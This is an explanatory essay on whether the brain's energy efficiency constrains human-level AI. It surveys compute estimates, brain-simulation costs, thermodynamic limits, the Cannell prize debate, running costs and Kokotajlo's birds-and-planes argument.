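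In 2016 Sandberg applied the distinction to energy. He concluded that a newly designed AI's energy needs may have little to do with an emulation's, because the AI might work directly with high-level ideas, without the billions of neural firings that represent them in a brain. For example, a computer can sort a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour, even though the brain does far more low-level processing in that time than the computer does. Even among emulations, a simpler model of the neuron can reproduce much the same firing with about a hundredth of the arithmetic. Sandberg's argument shows that the energy needed to emulate a brain is a poor guide to how much AI will need. It doesn't show that AI will need little energy, because he allows that other designs could also be much less efficient than the brain.

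Dettmers calls it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows how the brain learns. Neurons use a lot of energy, and he argues that evolution must therefore have heavily optimised them to get the most out of the available food. This is a good reason to think the brain is efficient, for something made of cells, at the tasks that mattered to our ancestors. It is less convincing for tasks that evolution never selected for. A program that plays chess better than any human can have fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee's brain has perhaps a billion synapses. The human brain may be more efficient at science and engineering than at chess, but nobody knows by how much.

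Byrnes also disagrees with Dettmers about the cerebellum, which Dettmers thinks does almost all of the brain's computation. Byrnes thinks it exists largely to make up for how slowly signals travel along neurons, a problem that electronic circuits hardly have. If Byrnes is right, a machine could leave out most of the computation that Dettmers counts.

Byrnes estimated in 2023 that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough for human-level AI. By human-level he means able to invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann could, which is a stricter standard than doing a competent person's work. He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method but takes the low figure for synapses, 10¹⁴, and a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1 spikes per second, and allows one FLOP per spike at each synapse. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He would then cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers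 could write the brain's learning methods directly instead of simulating neurons, though he admits he has no justification for that particular number. He keeps 10¹⁴ as a cautious upper bound.

An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes therefore gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed about three years after people learn how to build one.

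He lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and will make up for it with scale. They might also settle on a needlessly complicated algorithm of which only a small part is useful, though he thinks somebody would soon notice. Finally, he allows that there may be a problem he hasn't thought of.

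His other main doubt is about memory. He had argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, although it has 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse counts separately, a machine might need 10 to 100 terabytes, far more than a gaming PC has. In June 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much would no longer fit in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, but he did not change his probabilities. These probabilities are one researcher's judgement about a machine that nobody has built, and the memory estimate is the less reliable part of that judgement.

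### What brain simulations cost

For emulation, there are measurements as well as estimates. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares simulations of a standard model of the cortical tissue beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface. The model has roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. Each neuron is simple. It adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold.

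In 2018, a simulation on 12 servers ran about two and a half times slower than real time and used 10 microjoules for each spike arriving at a synapse. By 2023, a single RTX 4090 graphics card ran the same simulation nearly four times faster than real time, using 0.074 microjoules per arrival. A cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips ran it 20 times faster than real time, using 0.048 microjoules per arrival. The simulation processes about 960 million arrivals per simulated second, so the system with the graphics card drew about 260 watts and the cluster about 920 watts.

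The brain uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules per arrival, according to figures that Senk and colleagues cite. A femtojoule is a billionth of a microjoule, so even the cluster used between 60,000 and 2.5 million times as much energy per arrival as the brain.

With Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second, simulating a whole brain in real time at the cluster's efficiency would draw between 0.5 and 48 megawatts. The actual draw would probably be higher, because a larger simulation has to send more signals between distant machines. An emulation at this level of detail would therefore use at least 10,000 times the brain's power, but a large data centre could probably supply it.

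Researchers have also simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. Earlier simulations were much smaller and slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a run on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. A later run on the same machine, with 6.04 billion neurons, took 322 seconds. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation used 18,432 nodes, each with two processors, and sustained 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

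That speed is only about 1% of those nodes' peak. Delivering spikes involves fetching small pieces of data from all over the memory and doing very little arithmetic on each, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. This illustrates Carlsmith's warning that a brain-like machine needs more than FLOP/s. Feng and colleagues give neither the power the computer drew nor the length of brain activity it simulated, so their figure can't be converted into the resources needed per second of brain time.

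Simulating neurons in more detail takes much more computation. Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer. It had only 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but represented each neuron's biology in much finer detail. It ran on 145,728 nodes at an estimated 7.3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron, compared with about 280,000 in the human-sized simulation. The two may have run at different speeds relative to real time, so the ratio of nearly 3,000 is only a rough guide to how much computation the extra detail adds.

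The human-sized simulation doesn't think or learn. Its synapses have fixed, random strengths, which the program regenerates whenever it needs them to save memory. Dettmers complained in 2015 that "brain simulations have no memories", and this one has none either. Lack of knowledge can also hold emulation back, even when there is enough computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. A laptop has ample power to simulate 302 neurons, but researchers didn't know what each neuron does with its inputs.

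### The efficiency each estimate implies

Dividing an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s by 20 watts gives the efficiency a machine would need to do that much computation on the brain's power. The table compares the results with Frontier's 8×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would fall between the first two rows and require about 60 times Frontier's efficiency. The comparison somewhat understates silicon's efficiency, because Frontier's rating is for arithmetic of much higher precision than the 8 bits Carlsmith thinks would be adequate, and less precise operations use less energy.

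| Computation (FLOP/s) | Source of the figure | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Multiple of Frontier's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end of mechanistic range | 5×10¹¹ | about 6 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 5×10¹³ | about 600 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end of mechanistic range | 5×10¹⁵ | about 60,000 |
| 10²¹ | Dettmers | 5×10¹⁹ | about 600 million |

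## How close the brain is to physical limits

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, a step in computing, and by that measure the brain uses millions of times more energy than the minimum. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, thinks this is the wrong comparison. He argues that the brain is about as efficient as a machine of its size could be if it were built from ordinary parts and cooled by blood. If he is right, nobody will build a machine that does much more on 20 watts than a brain does.

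### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

A bit of memory can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. The heat released must therefore be at least

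Q = kT ln 2.

This is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry, calls the result "somewhat disputed", but both sides in the argument about the brain accept it. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it comes to

1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97×10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this gives 6.7×10²¹, or about 7×10²¹, bit erasures per second.

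At the Landauer limit, the brain's power would allow about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, which is far more than neurons visibly perform. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second, the brain uses between 7 million and 700 million times the Landauer limit on each arrival. But the limit still counts against Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, because it allows fewer than seven erasures per operation. Adding two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases 8 bits, since 16 bits go in and 8 come out. A brain that did ordinary arithmetic at Dettmers's rate would therefore have to run at or beyond the limit.

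The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that such bounds are useful for countering the view that matching the brain takes as much computing as a very detailed biophysical simulation. They are extremely loose as estimates. In the interview, they were compared to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

The bound is loose partly because it leaves out most of the energy a working computer needs. It is a minimum for slow erasure, and faster erasure takes more energy. It also leaves out the energy for moving signals. The bound applies only to erasure, and a computer could in principle avoid most erasure through reversible computing, which means keeping enough information to run every step backwards. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), statistical physicists mostly ignore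 reversible computing because they regard it as a non-starter.

### Cannell's estimate of the practical limit

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell estimates the minimum energy for a conventional computer, one that turns its signal energy into heat as it runs. He starts with reliability. An energy barrier holds each bit in place, and random heat carries the bit over a barrier of energy E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1.6×10⁻²⁰ joules) fails about one time in 50, and a barrier of 1 electronvolt about one time in 10¹⁷. A chip with ten billion transistors can perform around 10¹⁹ switches a second in total, so it needs barriers of at least 1 electronvolt. Cannell gives a much lower error rate for that energy, one in 10²⁵, which by this formula would take about 1.5 electronvolts, but the difference hardly affects his argument. By his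 estimate, a reliable bit needs roughly 50 times the Landauer limit.

Cannell then applies this energy requirement to wires. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to copy the bit from the tile before it. At 1 electronvolt per tile, sending a bit along a millimetre of wire takes about 100 femtojoules. With weaker signals and error correction, it takes about 10. Real wires on chips use between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which Cannell considers strong support for his model. For the brain, he assumes that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. His figures imply about a million kilometres of wiring, which would need about 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones.

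Synapses need a separate calculation because Cannell treats each arriving spike as an analog multiplication by the strength of the synapse. The signal is the number of charged particles that cross, and if that number is N, it varies randomly by about √N. Telling 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision) therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, that is about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per spike arrival. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second, the synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

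The choice of 8 bits matters a great deal, because 5 bits would take only 1,000 particles. Cannell bases the choice partly on artificial neural networks, which need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. The measurements of real synapses he cites average about 5 bits, but he argues that synapses vary and that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

The minimum for the wires and synapses together is between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell compares this with a brain of 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. That is true if the minimum is 2 watts, but if it is 0.2 watts, a 20-watt brain uses 100 times the minimum.

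Neuroscientists' estimates of how the brain uses energy only partly agree with Cannell's calculation. Levy and Calvert's estimate of 0.2 watts for computation in the cortex is within his range for synapses. But they assign more than twenty times as much to communication, while he expects the two to use about the same amount. Some of the difference may come from how the energy is classified, since a synapse both passes on a signal and processes it. Taken at face value, Levy and Calvert's figures leave little room to make the brain's computation more efficient, but they imply that the brain uses at least four times as much energy for signalling as Cannell's model requires.

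### Why distance costs so much in a chip

Cannell's comparison of brains with GPUs depends less on his theory of wires, because it can use measurements of the energy needed to move data. A GPU keeps most of its model in separate memory chips, about 3 centimetres from the circuits that do the arithmetic. A network the size of the brain has about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths. At his figure of 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, moving all of them across that gap once takes 3,000 joules. Moving them 100 times a second, roughly the speed of neurons, takes 300 kilowatts.

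The brain never moves its connection strengths, because each synapse stores its own and uses it there. Only the neurons' outputs travel long distances, and they are about 10,000 times fewer than the connection strengths. A GPU has to fetch connection strengths from memory, but it reduces the number of fetches by using each one for many calculations. Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for one brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network and run about 1,000 copies of it side by side, using each fetched connection strength for all the copies.

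Cannell also attributes the brain's slowness to its limited energy budget. A machine with the brain's layout could run a thousand times faster, but each step would still use the same energy, so its power would rise from 10 watts to 10 kilowatts. At a million times the speed, it would draw 10 megawatts. With a fixed power budget, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large memory is more useful to an animal that must learn from decades of experience.

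### What Cannell concludes about AI

Cannell was mainly arguing against the idea that AI would improve explosively soon after matching people. Hardware might improve a millionfold after reaching human level if the brain is a million times less efficient than it could be. But if the brain is close to the physical limit, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time machines catch up.

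He also concludes that efficient AI will have to resemble the brain, keeping memory and processing together and using low-precision operations. He expects it to need something like an upbringing as well, and he recommends that people who want AI to be benevolent study neuroscience. He points out that artificial networks trained on photographs develop early layers similar to the first visual area of the cortex. People can recognise a complicated scene within a second, which allows time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one brain region to the next, so the brain's method can't be wasting many steps.

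The energy argument supports the first kind of resemblance much better than the second. Moving data takes a lot of energy in any machine made of ordinary wires, which is a good reason to keep memory close to processing, but not to expect a machine to learn as a child does. A commenter on a later post objected that Cannell's evidence on software comes mostly from vision, and that he has no comparable argument about general reasoning. Cannell agreed that this side of his case was "softer and less quantitative". He also accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks new to it, such as multiplying large numbers.

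He still thought human-level AI was possible. In 2022 he estimated that people who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train about 1,000 human-level agents on about 1,000 GPUs, in a month or less, for about $1 million. Each agent would draw a kilowatt or less, and the world could power billions of them. With more brain-like hardware, he expected each agent to need about 10 watts.

### Does a reliable erasure have to cost more?

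The most direct reply is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil. DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but argues that erasing the bit need not waste the barrier's energy, because some of it can be recovered.

A slow erasure shows how. Suppose that a particle can sit in either of two wells, and its position stores the bit. An operator lets the particle move between the wells and gradually raises the energy of the "1" well. Raising the well takes work only if the particle is still in it. When the well is E higher than the other, the chance of that is 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)), so the average work is

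∫ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2,

adding up from zero to a very large E. By the time the well is 1 electronvolt higher, the particle has almost certainly left, with a chance of about one in 10¹⁷ that it hasn't. The operator gets the reliability of a 1-electronvolt barrier for about a fiftieth of the energy.

*Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), DaemonicSigil's follow-up, led to a long argument over whether this works. Cannell objected that moving the wells must itself use energy, and that an average over many erasures doesn't give the energy a single reliable erasure needs. DaemonicSigil replied that the wells move in the same way every time, so moving them creates no new information to erase. Cannell quoted Mike Frank, a reversible computing researcher, who had written that any reliable irreversible device must dissipate about 1 electronvolt per operation.

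Frank then joined the discussion and explained that he had been describing conventional designs, which throw away the energy of their signals. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses of them leave out the energy needed to run the controls. Frank's answer supports DaemonicSigil on what physics permits, but Cannell's figure still applies to the computers people now build. Nobody knows how much of the fifty-fold gap a practical machine could close.

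### The dispute over wires

Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving one. DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had allowed for exceptions such as light and superconducting wires, but he thought light would take up too much space for short connections on a chip and superconductors were impractical. DaemonicSigil replied that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell may be right that these methods are impractical, but that is a judgement about engineering that a later invention could overturn.

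In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes argued that Cannell was wrong even about ordinary metal wires. He says engineers run wires at the same voltage as transistors because it is simpler. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times as much energy as they need.

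Byrnes can also explain why Cannell's model gives roughly the right answer for chips. A wire and the metal near it act as an unintended capacitor, which loses energy CV² each time the voltage rises and falls, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. On average, only half of the bits in a message differ from the one before, so the cost per bit is half of that. With 0.09 picofarads per millimetre, which Byrnes considers achievable, and 0.5 volts, the loss is

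½ × 0.09×10⁻¹² × 0.5² ≈ 1.1×10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 11 femtojoules per millimetre.

Even without any tiles, this is within Cannell's range of 10 to 100. Byrnes adds that the tile picture doesn't describe a real wire. When a transistor raises the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the whole wire rises together. Neighbouring sections never hold different bits, so none of them has to overwrite another.

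To use the lower voltage, engineers would need either billions of tiny converters that raise it again at each transistor, or a new kind of switch. Byrnes describes several candidate switches, including mechanical ones that carry more charge than a single electron. He believes the physics is sound but doesn't particularly expect any of them to reach commercial chips.

Thick cables provide a test of the general claim. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell said he would change his mind at once if somebody found an ordinary wire that measurably used less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. A physicist who posts as spxtr worked through the case of a 100-metre coaxial cable. If a transmitter puts in 1 watt, the cable loses 906 milliwatts as heat and delivers 94. Given the noise at the far end, the delivered signal could carry 160 billion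 bits a second. The loss is then

0.906 ÷ (1.6×10¹¹ × 10⁵) ≈ 0.06×10⁻¹⁵ joules, or 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

That is more than 30 times below Cannell's threshold. Cannell answered that real cable systems use 1 to 5 femtojoules, and spxtr replied that those figures include the powered electronics at each end and are only upper limits. The calculation assumes an ideal receiver, so it isn't the measurement Cannell asked for. It still makes a universal minimum for metal wires very hard to defend, though it doesn't show that wires thin enough for a chip or a brain could do as well.

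Cannell ended up defending a narrower claim, that designers face a steep trade-off between the energy a wire uses and the space it takes up. His evidence was that evolution and engineers had arrived at similar figures. By his estimate, the thinnest nerve fibres use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and fibres with an insulating sheath use about 5, close to the figure for the best chip wires. Byrnes's account of transistor voltages explains the figure for chips but not the one for nerves, so the similarity may support Cannell's claim. It could also be a coincidence, and two examples are too few to tell.

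### How much work does a synapse do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. In the prize discussion he asked how the brain could be near the limit when each spike involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions, and cells must pump them all back afterwards. Cannell answered that, for that energy, a synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies incoming signals by it and updates it. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same.

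DaemonicSigil's minimum is far lower than Cannell's. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally involves erasing at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's version with charged particles takes about 6,000. If the brain spends its 20 watts on 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second, each arrival uses about 20 times Cannell's minimum and about 400,000 times DaemonicSigil's. The ratios differ because the two writers disagree about what a competing device would have to be made of.

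Another commenter in the prize discussion doubted that either figure measured the brain's useful work, because the brain might use only a small part of its synaptic activity for thinking. Cannell replied that this was a question about software, since a GPU also has a rated speed whether or not its programs use it well. That is a fair defence of his hardware comparison, but it means the comparison can't show how much energy human-level thinking needs.

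In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), an Open Philanthropy interview, the physicist Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. He mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Because the brain uses so much energy, Wolpert, another physicist Open Philanthropy interviewed, presumes, as Dettmers does, that evolution has highly optimised it. Riedel and Wolpert could both be right, because a brain made of cells could be highly optimised and still be far from physical limits.

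### The outcome of the prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced the prize in April 2023 because he found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't judge whether it was correct. Cannell offered to match the $250. The contest drew more than 100 technical comments, and in July *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) named Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil as winners of $150 each. Erdil had pressed both sides to state exactly where they disagreed.

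The prizes rewarded new and substantial arguments, whether or not they were right, and the organiser, Gietelink Oldenziel, described his judgement as a layman's, so the result is not an expert verdict against Cannell. But he had been sympathetic enough to give a talk on Cannell's views, and he was much more sceptical after the contest. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, although he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

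During the debate, Cannell agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", and he called his use of the word "fundamental" for wires regrettable. He also accepted that a reversible computer could one day use less energy than the brain. A commenter objected that he had calculated the effect of shrinking the brain with a formula for objects that lose heat only by radiation. Cannell replied that he had meant the temperature without cooling and that the point wasn't central. Among his critics, DaemonicSigil agreed that current technology uses about 1 electronvolt per bit, and Byrnes agreed that light won't soon replace most of the wiring on chips.

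They still disagree about whether the tile model describes anything real, and about how precisely a synapse must work and how much energy that requires. The largest open question is whether engineers will ever make the more efficient devices that physics allows.

### What each answer would mean for a 20-watt machine

If Cannell is right about conventional devices, a machine that carries out the same operations as the brain can't use much less energy. It could still run on 20 watts, as the brain does, but its hardware would have to be nearly as energy-efficient as such devices can be. Silicon may never be that efficient. In one model that Cannell cites, chips at their physical limits would still use about a third of the energy that chips used in 2021. A machine with less efficient hardware could run on 20 watts only if it needed fewer operations than the brain.

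If his critics are right, a machine could be perhaps five or six orders of magnitude less efficient than physics allows and still match the brain on the brain's budget. That would remove one reason for thinking such a machine impossible, but it wouldn't provide a design. Riedel notes that people can already build devices that come close to Landauer's limit, but these are very specialised and made for experiments that test the limit.

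Either way, the limit applies to what a machine can do with each watt, and an engineer can supply more watts. One participant in the prize discussion thought that the brain does operate close to maximum efficiency, but he still worried about a computer that could do more than he could by using 10 kilowatts, or 10 megawatts.

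## Why a larger budget weakens the argument

A machine's computing speed is its energy efficiency multiplied by its power. The limits in the argument from the brain's budget mostly concern efficiency. A limit on what a machine can compute with 20 watts therefore doesn't apply to a machine that uses 20 kilowatts, which at the same efficiency computes a thousand times as fast.

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. At Frontier's efficiency of 8×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, that would take 12.5 kilowatts, and the top of his mechanistic range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would take 1.25 megawatts. Even Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s would take 12.5 gigawatts, less than the 20 gigawatts Gartner expects AI servers to draw in 2026. A machine that size would be extremely expensive, but its power draw would not make it impossible.

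This reply to Dettmers assumes that someone can pay for the extra power and that a large machine can use all of it on one task. Dettmers disputes the second assumption.

### The electricity bill

Steven Byrnes initially wrote that nobody would be much bothered if an AGI server had 10,000 times the brain's volume, mass and power, because its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. Such a server would weigh 14 tonnes, fill 14 cubic metres and draw 200 kilowatts.

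A reader checked the sum. At 9 cents a kilowatt-hour, about the cheapest American price at the time, 200 kilowatts cost $18 an hour, more than the $14.25 minimum wage in Massachusetts, where Byrnes lived. The reader had also recently been quoted about 40 cents a kilowatt-hour for space in a data centre, where the price has to cover things like cooling, backup power and security. At that rate the server would cost $80 an hour.

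Byrnes traced his mistake to the brain's wattage. He had used 12 watts, a figure he had heard somewhere and not checked. At 10,000 times that power and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $12 an hour. With 20 watts for the brain, it costs $20. He changed the factor from 10,000 to 1,000, which lowers the cost to $2 an hour and leaves room for cooling and higher electricity prices.

The reader also mistakenly supposed that a large American house could just about supply 200 kilowatts. The reader's own figures, a 200-amp supply at 120 volts with a 20% safety margin, give 19 kilowatts, which is nearly enough for Byrnes's server at its corrected wattage.

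Electricity is only part of the cost of running a machine. A fuller estimate for 2026 assumes that electricity costs 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, cooling and conversion losses add 30% to the power draw, and each accelerator costs $50,000 with its share of the server and network. Each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts, so 20 kilowatts runs about 13 of them. With cooling and conversion losses, the machine draws 26 kilowatts, which costs about $3 an hour. The hardware costs about $670,000, or $15 an hour if it lasts five years and never stands idle. The total is about $18 an hour, of which electricity is about a sixth.

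Byrnes's corrected claim therefore holds for electricity but not for the whole machine, which would cost slightly more per hour than the $15 minimum wage that Massachusetts adopted in 2023. The machine would still be much cheaper than an engineer or a lawyer. The original server, with 10,000 times the brain's power, would cost about $183 an hour, and few people earn that much.

The reader thought people would build a demonstration machine even if it were a million times less efficient than the brain. It would draw 20 megawatts and use $2,000 of electricity an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, which a large company could afford for an experiment. But until engineers made it more efficient, the reader doubted that even a machine costing about $60 an hour would change much unless it could do highly skilled work.

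### Why evolution kept the brain's budget small

A brain ten times as large, built the same way, would use 200 watts. The body would then need about 263 watts at rest instead of 83, or 5,400 kilocalories a day. For an animal that has to find its own food, such a brain would have to provide a large benefit to justify the extra energy.

A brain with ten times the mass and heat output would also have trouble staying cool. Blood leaves the human brain about 0.4 °C warmer than it enters, and with ten times the heat and the same flow, it would leave 4 °C warmer. To keep the difference at 0.4 °C, the heart would have to send 7.5 litres of blood a minute to the head, more than a resting heart pumps to the entire body. The neck would have to support 14 kilograms of brain, and mothers would have to give birth to babies with much larger heads.

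None of this applies to a data centre, which runs on electricity bought from a grid, can be cooled with as much water as its racks need, and never has to move.

Daniel Kokotajlo adds in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution was constrained by learning time as well as energy. An animal with a childhood ten times as long would be much more likely to be eaten before it could reproduce. Animals therefore evolved instincts that a machine with more training might not need. Animals also have to decide how to move in less than five seconds to survive, whereas a machine can work on a proof for hours.

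Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that because of these pressures, the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. Suppose human-level AI required only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. Evolution would still have favoured a small, intricate and efficient brain, because the large simple one would need too much food and be too heavy to carry. We would therefore expect an efficient brain whether AI is easy or hard to build, and evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

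That is a good answer to anyone who infers difficulty from efficiency alone, but it doesn't show that the large, simple network would work. Evolution never produced one, so we can't learn from the brain how much worse a design can be and still reach human level, or whether it would need ten times the brain's budget or ten million times.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Kokotajlo's main example is flight. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things that birds did and machines couldn't, such as flapping, soaring for long distances without flapping, and steering without crashing. Nobody fully understood how birds did these things. Engineers built aeroplanes without a complete theory of flapping flight, and they still don't have one.

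According to Kokotajlo, aeroplanes didn't need to be nearly as energy-efficient as birds either. He thinks a bird that wasted as much energy as an aeroplane would probably die quickly, but an aeroplane's owner can buy more fuel.

The first aeroplanes did need an engine that was powerful for its weight. Kokotajlo guessed that powered flight had arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. He then had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for historical engines. Their power per kilogram rose over the decades, and the Wright brothers flew around the time it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo infers that the Wrights flew first because of their experiments and insights, but that the decade of the first flight depended on progress in engines.

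For AI, he thinks the equivalents of engine power are the size of the network and the length of its training. More computing power should make it easier to find a design for AI that works, just as engines a hundred times as powerful would have let people fly in crude machines that needed far less insight to design. He doesn't claim that enlarging a bad design makes it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with such an engine.

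Kokotajlo calls the example weak evidence and would like someone to examine other cases of people trying to build something nature had already produced. His engine data have gaps, and the weight recorded for many of the steam engines is that of a whole locomotive, which makes them look worse than they were.

Flight also offers some support to the other side. Early aeroplanes didn't need a bird's fuel economy, but they did need enough power for their weight, because an engine that is too heavy for its power can't lift itself. Adding a second engine doesn't help, because it adds weight as well as power. Whether computers face a similar limit depends on what happens as chips are added. If more chips can be added until there are enough, energy efficiency is like fuel economy and affects the electricity bill, but if each extra chip interferes with the others, efficiency is more like power-to-weight,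 and a machine that falls short can't make up for it by being bigger.

The size of the gap matters too. People will pay for a machine that uses several times as much fuel as a bird, but not for one that uses a billion times as much.

Kokotajlo accepts that sceptics could succeed if they showed both that AI needs some property of the brain and that people won't find out how to reproduce it soon after they can train networks of the brain's size. He thinks the ability to learn from few examples is a better candidate for such a property than energy efficiency. An AI that needed many examples could still learn to drive trucks, because there is plenty of data on driving. But if it learned to run companies by trial and error, it would make very expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it had finished learning. He sketches this argument without accepting it.

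### Cannell and Kokotajlo on whether energy matters

In the comments on Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, Kokotajlo argued that energy efficiency was irrelevant to predicting AI. He asked who would care if a machine used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, so long as it was smarter and thought a thousand times faster.

Cannell replied that this was "almost obviously false", because a design that used a billion times as much power as the brain (20 gigawatts) would probably be too expensive to train.

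Kokotajlo replied that cheese is a constraint on AI in the same sense that energy is, since a machine that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would not be viable. Nobody worries about the cheese constraint because no plausible design comes anywhere near the limit. He agreed that a billionfold gap in energy would be a problem but said that a thousandfold gap would not, and Cannell's own estimate was that GPUs were only about a hundred times less efficient than the brain.

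Cannell's prices mostly support Kokotajlo. Cannell put the power and cooling for each of his one-kilowatt agents at about $2,000 a year. Renting the hardware, with power included, would cost about $5,000 a year on a cheap marketplace or $20,000 from a supplier to large businesses. Energy would therefore be between a tenth and two-fifths of the cost, whereas Kokotajlo had thought it was less than a tenth.

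But Cannell also made an argument about speed. His 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 agents, but only at human speed. A developer who bought a million GPUs would get a million copies, none of them thinking any faster. Chips laid out more like a brain could run many different minds at a hundred times human speed for the same money, so he expected them to replace GPUs eventually. He also argued that a machine 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a person couldn't compete for work, since energy makes up about 0.1% of what a worker costs. Byrnes's reader found much the same threshold for minimum-wage work.

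Kokotajlo and Cannell ended up disagreeing less than they had thought. Kokotajlo said that his essay on birds and planes didn't really contradict Cannell's, and that he wouldn't have objected to the prediction that AI would become more brain-like if Cannell had explained it in terms of chips from the start. Both thought the first human-level AI could run on GPUs and waste a lot of energy. Cannell thought the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, while Kokotajlo expected that larger machines would lead to human-level AI before new insights did.

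Kokotajlo seems right that energy need not hold back the first human-level AI. Cannell's point applies more to what happens afterwards, when companies compete on price and the world's power supply limits how many machines can run. Even then, energy use is a poor measure of ability, since, as Kokotajlo pointed out, the staff of SpaceX use no more calories than the same number of schoolchildren.

### What it costs to be large

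Two computers a kilometre apart can't work together as closely as two circuits on one chip. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre, and better engineering can't make it much faster.

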